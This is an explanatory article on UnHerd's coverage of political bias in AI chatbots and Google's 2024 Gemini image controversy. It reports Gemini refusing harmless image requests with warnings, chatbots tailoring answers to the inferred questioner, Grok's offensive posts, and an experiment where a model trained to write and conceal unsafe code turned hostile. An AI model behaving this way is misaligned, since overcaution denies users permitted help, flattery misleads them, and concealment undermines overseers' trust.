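# UnHerd on political bias in AI chatbots and the 2024 Google Gemini controversy

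## UnHerd, Freddie Sayers and the idea of "woke AI"

UnHerd is a British news and opinion website. The hedge fund manager Paul Marshall and the conservative activist Tim Montgomerie founded it in London in July 2017, and Freddie Sayers is its editor-in-chief. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, UnHerd began publishing articles on the then-new complaint that chatbots lean towards the liberal left. The complaint reached a much larger public in February 2024, when Google's chatbot Gemini generated images of black Vikings and Asian popes and Google paused the feature that produced them. By then critics were calling such systems "woke AI".

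### The site and its owner

Marshall was involved in finance and politics before he moved into media. He stood for Parliament in 1987 for the SDP-Liberal Alliance, a centrist pact, and in May 2016 he gave £100,000 to the official Brexit campaign, according to Prospect's *The Marshall plan*. UnHerd launched a year later. The Hub, a Canadian site, traces it to the founders' belief that the British media had treated the Leave side unfairly. On launch day Fraser Nelson, in *Welcome to the herd, UnHerd*, placed it in the "centre-right blogosphere" and noted that it had no paywall, though it has one now. Nelson was then editor of The Spectator, the conservative weekly that Marshall bought seven years later.

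Marshall made that purchase through Old Queen Street Ventures, which publishes UnHerd and trades as OQS Media. The company paid £100 million in September 2024 for The Spectator and its sister art magazine, Apollo. Bron Maher (2024) reported in *Paul Marshall pledges to fix ‘underinvestment’ in Spectator as sale goes through* that the company had promised to keep The Spectator and UnHerd as separate titles with independent editorial structures. Marshall is also one of the main investors in the television channel GB News.

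UnHerd's audience is hard to estimate. AFP's *Paul Marshall* says Marshall's media empire reaches millions of Britons, but that empire includes a television channel. The site does have political access. James Ball notes in *Paul Marshall, the man who owns the right* that it got the first European sit-down interview with JD Vance as US vice-president.

UnHerd and its observers disagree about its politics. In *Our Mission*, UnHerd's editors say they aim to "challenge herd mentality wherever we see it" and declare no allegiance to any party or tradition. Ivor Gaber (2024), in *What the Spectator takeover means for the UK's right-wing media and politics*, calls its line generally right-of-centre, though not consistently pro-Conservative. ABC News' *Hedge fund investor snaps up UK's The Spectator magazine for $131 million* calls it "conservative", and AFP calls it "centre-right-leaning". Ball,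 who is hostile to UnHerd, acknowledges that it still runs some pieces from the left but thinks it relies on endlessly repeating culture-war arguments. Only AllSides' *UnHerd Media Bias*, from a company that rates outlets for slant, rates it "Center", with low confidence. Gaber's description probably fits best. It also helps explain why UnHerd took up chatbot bias so early, though it has no bearing on whether the bias was real.

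*Making Media Great Again*, in the London Review of Books, reports that Marshall, UnHerd's owner, believes critical theory, an academic tradition concerned with power and oppression, has "infected" newsrooms, HR departments "and even Big Tech". An UnHerd writer who finds progressive dogma inside Google is therefore agreeing with him. Still, none of the articles on chatbots described below mentions Marshall, and agreement is weak evidence that he told the writers what to say.

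### What Sayers wrote, and who wrote about chatbots

Before joining UnHerd in 2019, Sayers founded the news site PoliticsHome and was editor-in-chief of the polling company YouGov. He is now chief executive of OQS Media and editor-in-chief of UnHerd, and he became publisher of The Spectator and Apollo when Marshall bought them. He also hosts UnHerd's interview show on YouTube, according to *Freddie Sayers*, a 2026 event biography from the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce.

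Sayers does not appear to have written about chatbot bias. UnHerd's author page, *Freddie Sayers*, lists several dozen articles and interviews between November 2020 and July 2026, on lockdowns, Ukraine, gender and other subjects. None of the titles mentions Gemini, ChatGPT or any other chatbot. The closest in theme are two pieces on censorship and disinformation, from May 2021 and April 2024, and a September 2025 interview with the writer Paul Kingsnorth about "the Machine". The list may well be incomplete, and Sayers may have discussed chatbots on video, in a newsletter or on social media. But the known coverage is by other people and can't be taken as Sayers's opinion, because an editor can publish an argument without sharing it, and UnHerd tells its readers that its writers often disagree.

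The main pieces are these:

- 7 December 2022: Rob Lownie, who is on the staff, reported for UnHerd on tests in which ChatGPT gave left-liberal answers, and tried some culture-war questions of his own.
- 20 December 2022: Brian Chau, a mathematician and software engineer, argued in UnHerd that OpenAI's content filters were part of the cause.
- 22 March 2023: David Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, who had run the tests that Lownie reported, described in UnHerd how $300 of computing had produced a right-leaning model.
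- 10 November 2023: UnHerd released Florence Read's video interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One question in UnHerd's transcript concerned AI and freedom of speech.
- Late February 2024: an article in UnHerd mocked Gemini's pictures, and Google with them, within days of the pause.
- 9 July 2025: Mary Harrington, a contributing editor, wrote in UnHerd about antisemitic posts by Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, and compared them with Gemini's failure.

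Harrington's article seems to be the latest. The three earliest all draw on Rozado's work. Lownie reported his tests, Chau began from his explanation of them, and Rozado wrote the third article himself. UnHerd's early case therefore depended heavily on one researcher's measurements.

### How a political lean gets into a chatbot

All of Rozado's tests were political orientation tests, questionnaires that place respondents on a political scale according to how far they agree with statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". Such a test can show that a chatbot leans but not why, and the lean could have come from at least four places.

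Political bias can first enter a chatbot through its training text. Companies build chatbots on language models, programs that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write. After this stage, the model is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives in the style of its training text. If that text included far more newspaper and university prose than talk radio, the model's most likely completion of a sentence about immigration will sound more like a newspaper, even if nobody intended it.

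A base model makes a poor assistant, so the company fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In one common form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same question and mark the best one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the model until it produces answers that the second program scores highly. The model thus picks up the raters' own preferences, or those the company instructs them to apply. A rater who marks down every harsh remark about a minority but lets harsh remarks about bankers through teaches the model something political, even if the rater isn't thinking about politics.

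A content filter is a program, separate from the model, that scores text. Chau described the one OpenAI used in late 2022, which compared text with examples that people had labelled and scored it from 0 to 1 in each of seven categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. The filter flags text that scores above a threshold. Any political bias in the filter comes from the labelled examples and the choice of threshold. This kind of filter can block an answer but can't write one, so it can't have produced the opinion ChatGPT gave Lownie when it strongly disagreed with the line about free markets and justified its answer.

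The last route is the quickest. A company can add standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation, or have software alter a user's request before it reaches the image generator, which is called prompt rewriting. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Gemini rewrote requests to make its pictures more diverse. Grok is an example from the opposite political direction. After Grok's outburst of July 2025, Musk's company xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which had caused the trouble. In the account that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI named a handful of lines, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

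These routes differ in how much they reveal about a company. Somebody chose to write an instruction, even if nobody foresaw the result, while a lean in the training text may be an accident of what the internet contains. Rozado's longer report of March 2023, the Manhattan Institute's *Danger in the Machine*, allows for both explanations, tracing bias to training data, to designers' "conscious or unconscious" decisions and to feedback from users. A company can delete an instruction quickly, but correcting a lean from the training text may require more training.

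Fine-tuning, filters and instructions are also the usual tools of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Without them, a chatbot would help with burglary as readily as with homework. The dispute over "woke AI" is mostly about deciding where to steer AI systems, which Bostrom told Read is a separate problem from being able to steer them.

### The phrase "woke AI"

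"Woke" began in Black American speech as a word for being alert to racial injustice. By the time ChatGPT appeared, conservatives were using it as a term of abuse for progressive views on race, sex and politics in general. It is unclear who first applied it to AI. It was in use by 23 March 2023, when the American conservative magazine The Federalist published *ChatGPT 2.0 Is More Powerful And Still Woke*, which quoted Rozado's report. The word "still" suggests that readers already knew the charge. UnHerd's Gemini article dates the "concern and mockery" to late 2022, and is the only UnHerd piece listed above that uses "woke" in its text. Lownie and Rozado referred to bias, and Chau to progressive ideology.

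The phrase "woke AI" reached the mainstream press through the Gemini controversy. On 24 February 2024 The New York Times published Ross Douthat's column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024), which opened by imagining a 1956 science-fiction story about a "Truth Engine" that could answer any question. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The US budget office later issued a memorandum, M-26-04, which Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* takes as a sign that officials consider political bias in AI a serious problem.

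People who use the label usually make two allegations. The first is that a chatbot's answers favour the left, or that it applies its rules unevenly. *How Chatbots became Political*, for example, describes Gemini refusing to argue one side of an issue on the grounds that it was harmful, then arguing the other. Anyone can check this by questioning the chatbot. The second allegation is that the bias is intentional, which requires evidence from inside the companies. Chau's position on intent hardened over time. The 2022 article found no overt partisans among the people who wrote OpenAI's filter and blamed discrimination law instead. By 2024, in *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, published in the newsletter From the New World, Chau was accusing OpenAI of "intentional manipulation" of ChatGPT in favour of far-left views.

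Critics of the "woke AI" label think it mistakes basic decency or technical errors for ideology. In December 2023, users complained that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was too progressive, and Musk promised to correct its "political bias". Boing Boing's *Elon Musk's AI is too woke for its target audience* describes that bias as "basic human decency". The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* treats Gemini's pictures as technical inaccuracies that conservative commentators seized on as proof of a plot.

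Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, whom The Listener quotes, argues that chatbots look "woke" because companies train them to be helpful, kind and truthful, and that a model trained to be the opposite picks up every antisocial habit in the language. The evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write unsafe computer code and conceal the fact. The model also gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects, including that humans should be enslaved. Cooper's argument explains fairly well why a chatbot will not tell racist jokes, but it explains less well its answers about taxes or free markets, which kindness does not settle. Rozado's $300 model suggests that a company could move a chatbot to the right on such questions, although the UnHerd article reports only how that model answered political questions, not whether it stayed civil.

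Later tests mostly support the part of the charge that outsiders can check, which is that chatbots' answers lean left. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* concludes that chatbots have historically skewed liberal, "and sometimes deliberately so", but warns that political pressure to tilt them towards conservatives would also damage trust. In June 2026 The Washington Post tested the models behind several chatbots with political questions designed by academic researchers. Kevin Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer and only right-leaning arguments once. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers.

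## UnHerd's explanations of ChatGPT's political lean

In ChatGPT's first four months, UnHerd's writers pointed to three possible sources of its lean. Lownie relayed the idea that it came from the training text, Chau blamed OpenAI's content filter, and Rozado showed how cheaply fine-tuning could move a model. All three could contribute to a chatbot's lean, but their effects should differ. If the training text is responsible, a base model should already lean. If fine-tuning is responsible, the lean should appear only afterwards. A filter outside the model should affect which answers get through, but not their content.

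### The training text

Lownie's article in UnHerd reported on a Substack post that Rozado had published two days earlier. One of Rozado's questionnaires had classed ChatGPT's answers as "establishment liberal". Rozado thought the most likely reason was that OpenAI had trained the model on internet text in which establishment sources were overrepresented. Lownie took this to mean that there was no need to suspect "a software developer with a malevolent streak", and pointed instead to Google and Wikipedia, which in Lownie's view favour accepted liberal opinions.

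Lownie then asked ChatGPT about newer controversies. It replied that trans women are women, and that the theory that Covid came from a laboratory was "not widely accepted by the scientific community". The first answer takes a side in a dispute largely about values. The second is much weaker evidence of a political lean, because it is a claim about what scientists believed, which readers could check, and the model's training data ended in 2021.

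Rozado's guess about the training text was harder to check because that required testing base models. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 questionnaires, ten times each, to 24 models tuned for conversation and to five base models. Most of the tuned models came out left of centre. The base models came out close to the centre, about where random answers would land. At face value, this means the training text did not cause the lean.

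Rozado calls the base models' near-centre scores "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". Base models have not been trained to answer questions, so they often respond with something that isn't an answer. On average, 42 per cent of their responses were invalid, against 11 per cent for the tuned models. Rozado used another language model to match each response to one of the permitted answers. In a sample of base-model responses, its matches agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the tuned models. A score near the centre can come from moderate opinions or from noise that cancels out, and noise seems likelier here. The lean might even be present in a base model already and appear only when fine-tuning, however neutral, teaches the model to answer coherently.

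Free writing is a better test of base models than questionnaires are. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had base models write about policies and politicians, and they leaned slightly left, though much less than tuned models. Rozado also qualified the original guess about establishment sources, saying that Wikipedia, news articles and academic papers probably make up only a small part of the training text, judging by open-source models.

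OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training text, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined three open-source models instead. They sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset used to train the base models, and had language models label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about one document in twenty was political. Every dataset had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The labelling system missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in validation tests, so the real imbalance may be larger.

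Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the text with the models' own positions on eight policy issues. The correlation was 0.88, and most of the base models already showed it. This favours the explanation that Lownie passed on, at least in its general form. However, eight issues are not many, a correlation can't prove that the text caused the lean, and none of the models is ChatGPT. The left-right labels also don't show whether "establishment" institutions wrote the left-leaning documents.

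### OpenAI's content filter

Chau, writing in UnHerd two weeks after Lownie, accepted that training text might explain some of the bias. But Chau thought OpenAI also had explicit policies, applied through its content filter, that stopped ChatGPT from stating "politically inconvenient facts". Chau's main evidence was a passage from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which OpenAI's researchers describe the filter.

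Chau's description of the filter is slightly off, because the filter learned from the labelled examples and no longer uses them. Markov and colleagues started with a small GPT model and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next word, with eight small networks that each give a score for one category. Five categories are broad: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover the worst cases, such as sexual content involving minors and hateful threats. OpenAI was still working on the harassment category and left it out of the public version, which is why Chau lists seven.

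The passage Chau quoted describes invented training sentences that call a subject selfish, foolish or narrow-minded. A sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a group of people, such as Latinos, and as safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. Chau concluded that the filter would probably treat unwelcome statistics as hate, and gave the example of survey data on how people in different countries rate their own selfishness.

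The quotation begins "We mitigate the issue", but Chau never explains the issue. Earlier versions of the filter had scored the bare phrase "black women." as hateful, with high confidence. The phrase "all immigrants." caused a similar problem, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful, so the filter had learned to react to the phrase itself. OpenAI added the invented sentences to teach the filter that neither a group's name nor an unkind adjective is hateful on its own, so that it would stop flagging harmless mentions of a group. This is close to the opposite of what Chau inferred. Adding 69,000 such examples raised the filter's score from 0.417 to 0.551 on a measure of how well it detects hate without false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

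Chau's worry still has some merit. The paper's definitions allow neutral statements about a group but not derogatory stereotypes, so a survey finding should pass, though it is less certain that it would in practice. Markov and colleagues admit that the filter may still give higher hate scores to text containing the word "gay", that labelling is subjective, and that much of their data is US-centric. A filter with those faults may well have flagged some legitimate statistics, but that would have been an error under OpenAI's rules and wouldn't prove a policy against inconvenient facts.

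Chau's link between the filter and discrimination law has even less support. His evidence is a sentence in another paper with an OpenAI co-author, where the legal concept of protected classes is called a useful starting point for thinking about some biases in language models. Researchers can borrow categories from the law without acting under legal pressure. Markov and colleagues give more ordinary reasons for filtering, including customers' desire to "reduce brand risk".

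A filter that can block answers but not write them could still have skewed ChatGPT's overall output by blocking one side's answers more often. But a remark about free markets or taxes contains very little that would raise a hate or violence score. Filters could also affect a model's political lean indirectly, a possibility Chau did not raise. Markov and colleagues note that developers can use such filters to screen the text on which they train language models. If a filter removed more right-leaning text than left-leaning text, the model would learn from what remained. They mention screening as a general use, not as something OpenAI had done with ChatGPT.

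### Fine-tuning and the $300 model

Rozado's own article in UnHerd appeared in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It restated his main result, that 14 of 15 political orientation tests had classified ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. In the underlying paper, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), the exception was the Nolan Test, which placed ChatGPT in the centre. The paper also lists human raters, or the instructions they received, as a possible cause of the lean, alongside the training text and filters.

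Unlike ChatGPT, GPT-4 at first mostly refused to take sides. Rozado then told it to "take a stand and answer with a single word" before each test, and its answers leaned left much as ChatGPT's had. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to decline political questions, that training had hidden the lean without removing it.

The article also described Rozado's RightWingGPT, the $300 right-leaning model fine-tuned from the GPT-3 family. In the 2024 paper, Rozado describes how to make a version from GPT-3.5. The training set held nearly 32,000 pieces of text from magazines such as *National Review*, books by writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had generated. A counterpart trained on *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker* and similar material moved to the left.

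The experiment shows that a modest amount of fine-tuning is enough to give a model a political lean, but not that ChatGPT acquired its lean this way, let alone that anyone at OpenAI intended it. Rozado explicitly warns against reading the results as evidence of deliberate bias.

Fine-tuning data can be more lopsided than the original training text. Ceron and colleagues could examine both for one of their three models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to one in the main training text, but by 6.28 to one in the example answers used for fine-tuning. Political documents were scarcer in the fine-tuning data, so the higher ratio does not necessarily mean a stronger effect. Together with the mild lean in Rozado's base models, the difference suggests that some of the lean comes from the training text and that fine-tuning strengthens it or brings it out. Nobody outside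 OpenAI can confirm this for ChatGPT.

### "The freer the market, the freer the people"

This statement comes from the Political Compass, a popular 62-item online questionnaire, and disagreeing with it suggests left-wing economic views. When Rozado put it to ChatGPT, the reply was only "Disagree". Lownie got "Strongly disagree" and a justification. Lownie supposed that a user's earlier exchanges with the chatbot could affect its answers, but the difference could also be due to chance, because language models generate text partly at random.

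A larger study shows how much chance can affect the answers. In *More human than human*, a study led from the University of East Anglia, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) put all 62 statements 100 times to what they called ChatGPT. There was no neutral option, and the answers to some statements ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers also asked the model to answer as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. Its default answers had a correlation of 0.96 with its "Democrat" answers and −0.12 with its "Republican" ones. In a British version, the correlation with its answers as a Labour supporter was 0.98.

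The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the same 62 statements, including the one about free markets, to ChatGPT without forcing a choice. Their criticism of the study, AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, gives totals for the whole set:

| Format | Model | Refusals | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | GPT-3.5 | 33 of 62 | 24 of 62 |
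| Open question | GPT-4 | 52 of 62 | 5 of 62 |
| Multiple choice | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | not given | about 80 per cent |
| East Anglia prompt | text-davinci-003 | none | all |

In the few remaining cases, the chatbot said it had no personal opinions and then offered a view anyway. On those numbers, someone who asked GPT-4 about free markets in 2023 would probably have got no opinion, which can't be detected with a test that doesn't let the chatbot refuse.

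Text-davinci-003, in the last row of the table, was an older model, and according to AI as Normal Technology, ChatGPT did not run on it. The East Anglia prompt also asked for the model's answer, the Democrat's and the Republican's together. When another critic, Colin Fraser, reversed the order of the two parties, the model's "own" answers agreed mostly with the Republican ones. Motoki and colleagues had shuffled the order of the statements, but that does not correct for the order of the parties. Because of this serious flaw, the correlation of 0.96 deserves little weight.

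This objection does not invalidate Rozado's results, which came from a different procedure. In the 2024 study, Rozado presented each statement separately, varied the wording around it and found that scores changed little when a test was repeated. Random answers scored near the centre, while the tuned models scored on the left in test after test. Forced choice therefore exaggerates how often a chatbot voices a political opinion, but it doesn't easily explain why the opinions lean the same way.

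### Measurements since 2025

Most of the results from 2022 to 2024 came from multiple-choice tests, and companies have since replaced the models tested. Rozado's 2025 study, published by the Manhattan Institute, combined questionnaires with three analyses of free writing by 20 tuned models. The first compared their vocabulary with speeches in Congress, where Democrats more often say "gun violence" and Republicans "illegal immigrants". The second classified their policy recommendations as left, right or centrist, and the third measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. The tuned models leaned left on average by every method. In the combined ranking, Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b model was the least biased, followed by Grok, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most biased.

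A version of GPT-4o did much of the grading in that study, which is awkward because GPT-4o ranked among the more biased models. But human judges have reached a similar verdict. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-leaning bias in how chatbots treat contentious topics.

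OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) reported much smaller effects. The company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. These scores measure the amount of bias, not its direction, although charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

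OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so that figure is very weak evidence of how often its answers to political questions are biased. OpenAI used its own model to grade its models, and it wrote the definition of bias they were graded against.

The Washington Post's test of June 2026 produced a far less flattering result. Schaul limited answers to 30 words, and GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of them. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports 43 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with both sides in the rest. The word limit can't fully explain these results, because Gemini usually included both sides. But 30 words leave little room for two sides, and few users impose such a limit.

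Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, but in the Post's test Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. The company's politics can hardly explain that result. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their output, and the same may be true of Arya.

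Chatbots also lean liberal in longer conversations, with Grok as the exception. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn role-play and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that the difference from zero was not statistically significant. When Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, Grok was also the only one that had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

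Two studies from 2026 complicate the idea that a model has a fixed political position. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models and varied only what the person asking said about themselves. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' views 70 to 77 per cent of the time. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", that fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. When the person asking identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent.

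Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, and 75 per cent of the time the models chose the one that Democrats favour. They accept that the lean is real under ordinary test conditions, but a conservative who mentions their politics may get rather different answers from those Rozado and Lownie received. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a left-libertarian tendency among larger tuned models on the Political Compass, but does not treat that as proof that every model has a stable ideology.

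The type of question also matters. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in, and all 66 came out centre-left. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, using the government's official summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, and most of the other eight agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. They had been 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but were 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

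The referendum result calls for caution because GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 97.9 per cent of the votes, some of which dated from 2021. The model may have memorised the outcomes, which could make it appear closer to centrist parties because they tend to be on the winning side.

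## The Gemini image controversy and UnHerd's account of it

Researchers have used questionnaires and statistics to measure ChatGPT's political lean, and they still disagree about the results. Anyone could see that Gemini's pictures of America's founders as black were inaccurate, and Google admitted this within days. People argued about how the errors had happened and whether anyone had intended them.

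### The events of February 2024

Google introduced image generation on 1 February 2024, when its chatbot was still called Bard. Google's announcement for the Middle East and North Africa, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024), lists it among several new features. Bard became Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

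On 21 February an X account called End Wokeness posted Gemini's pictures of America's Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope. Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, reproduced the post the next day and thought it barely an exaggeration to say that Gemini had erased white people from history. Gemini gave other users a picture of a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. It also depicted Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, as two Asian men, according to The Week's *Artificial history*. Leslie, in *The Google Gemini Debacle Shows Us Why Office Politics Matters*, points out that standard requests repeatedly produced such pictures.

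Gemini also refused some requests for images of white people. The Daily Dot describes a user who asked for "happy white people" and received a warning that focusing on one racial group's happiness could "reinforce harmful stereotypes". The same user reported getting a result for "happy black people". The evidence for these refusals is mostly screenshots, and Gizmodo reports that Gemini turned down such requests only some of the time.

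Google responded on 21 February that drawing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". On the morning of Thursday 22 February it paused the generation of all pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the official explanation a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) and apologised for results that were "inaccurate or even offensive".

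By then users had moved on to Gemini's written answers. Elon Musk shared a screenshot in which Gemini called it difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and called this "completely unacceptable". Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) reports that he promised remedies including structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. Pichai went further than Raghavan, who had admitted mistakes in his post but not bias.

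### From a request to a picture

Google built the feature on Imagen 2, a separate model that turns descriptions into pictures. Such models learn from collections of images in which some people appear far more often than others, or in narrower roles, so a vague request produces a stereotype. The journalist John Herrman, quoted in Platformer, recalls that the image generator Midjourney would produce a pouting, slightly sexualised portrait of a white person from the one-word prompt "woman". The Washington Post found that another generator, Stable Diffusion, almost always drew food stamp recipients as black, although 63 per cent of recipients are white.

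Google therefore tuned its feature to show a range of people. For example, Raghavan says that users around the world who ask for pictures of football players or someone walking a dog may not want everyone shown to be of one ethnicity.

A request for a Viking, like one for a dog walker, doesn't specify race or sex, so a rule that fills such gaps with variety treats the two alike. The rule might add "black woman" to the description, and the image model would then draw a black woman in Viking dress. Nothing in this process checks whether such a person is historically plausible. Tuning the image model itself to favour varied faces would have much the same effect without changing the request.

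Google confirmed the general fault, saying its tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan did not mention prompt rewriting in his post. Platformer reported the rewriting as fact and advertised an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss why Gemini rewrote prompts. That makes rewriting very likely, but the exact wording of any instruction and who wrote it remain unconfirmed.

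Gemini did not vary the ethnicity of everyone it drew. The Spectator Australia's *Why we should worry about progressive AI* (2024) observes that it drew present-day Nigerians as black and historical Chinese kings as Asian. This pattern could come from a rule that applied only when the user named no ethnicity or nationality, which would cover a request for a pope but not one for a Chinese king. It could also come from a rule written specifically to reduce the number of white faces. The pictures alone aren't enough to tell which it was.

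Neither rule explains the refusals, because a user who asks for a white couple has already specified the couple's race. Platformer blamed prompt rewriting for the refusals as well, but rewriting should produce the wrong picture, not a lecture without a picture. Raghavan describes a separate fault, in which the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended" and mistaken harmless requests for sensitive ones.

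Raghavan does not explain why Gemini was so much more cautious about depicting white people. Google may have taught caution with examples that included many objectionable requests for all-white pictures and few for all-black ones, so that the model learned to treat the word "white" itself as a warning sign. OpenAI's content filter had learned in roughly this way to react to the phrase "all immigrants." Such an effect would be accidental, though it would depend on which requests people thought to include in the examples. Google has neither confirmed nor denied this explanation.

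### UnHerd's article

The UnHerd article probably came out on 22 or 23 February. Its writer says Google announced the pause "On Thursday", which was the 22nd, and does not mention Raghavan's post of the 23rd.

UnHerd's contributor argues that Google took a "much more prescriptive line" than OpenAI had. In ChatGPT's early days, users kept finding prompts that got round the rules, and OpenAI kept blocking them. Gemini already had a full set of rules at launch, which the writer jokes came from Netflix's content guidelines and a tract by Ibram X. Kendi, an American author on anti-racism. The writer adds that Gemini expressed uncertainty about whether Hamas is a terrorist organisation.

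The writer says none of this should surprise anyone, because Google's politics had been obvious for years. OpenAI and Midjourney may be largely progressive too, but they are small companies staffed mainly by technical people. Google has thousands of employees working on AI, including lawyers, marketers, salespeople and ethicists "whose job it is to produce policies and talk to regulators". The writer says these employees dread a summons from Congress and work in an atmosphere of fear stirred up by AI doomsayers.

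The article says two scandals had made Google even more sensitive. In 2015 its photo app labelled a black couple as gorillas. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethics unit, wrote a paper warning that AI models would probably "overrepresent hegemonic viewpoints" and absorb prejudices that could harm marginalised people. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. The writer concludes that Gebru lost her job but "certainly won the argument", and that Google then over-corrected and produced a model biased against the group it had supposedly favoured.

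The claim of over-correction is the best-supported part of the article. Raghavan wrote that the two faults had led the model to "overcompensate in some cases", and writers with no sympathy for UnHerd's politics reached the same conclusion. The Week thought the strange results more likely came from trying to avoid known racial and gender biases than from a plan to rewrite history. It is less clear that Gebru won. The passage UnHerd quotes is about biases inside the models, and Google's tuning covered up such biases in the pictures without removing them from the underlying model. Raghavan doesn't mention Gebru or the gorilla error, so the writer is guessing, though reasonably, that they influenced Gemini.

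The comparison with rivals is less convincing. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 3, Platformer's writer noticed that it was already adding gender and racial diversity to users' requests inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT had also once refused to show the same writer a picture of a teddy bear that it had made. Google's method was therefore ordinary for the industry. Google deserves criticism for its much worse results, but they give little reason to think that it alone was prescriptive.

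OpenAI also had policy staff, including a head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, who had left by the time of the controversy. Willner told Platformer that Google's fix "wasn't exactly elegant" and that those responsible probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available. If he was right, Google's trouble came from too little work on the problem rather than too many people writing policies. But Willner and UnHerd's writer were both guessing from outside Google, and the writer offers no evidence that lawyers or marketers had any part in tuning Gemini.

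### Culture, fear or haste

Raghavan explained what the system did wrong, while UnHerd's contributor tried to explain why a company of Google's size had released it in that state. Google was much less forthcoming about that. Nate Silver, the American statistician and election forecaster, said at the time that a request for an image of Vikings or ice hockey players is "the base case, not an edge case". A few minutes of testing should have exposed the problem.

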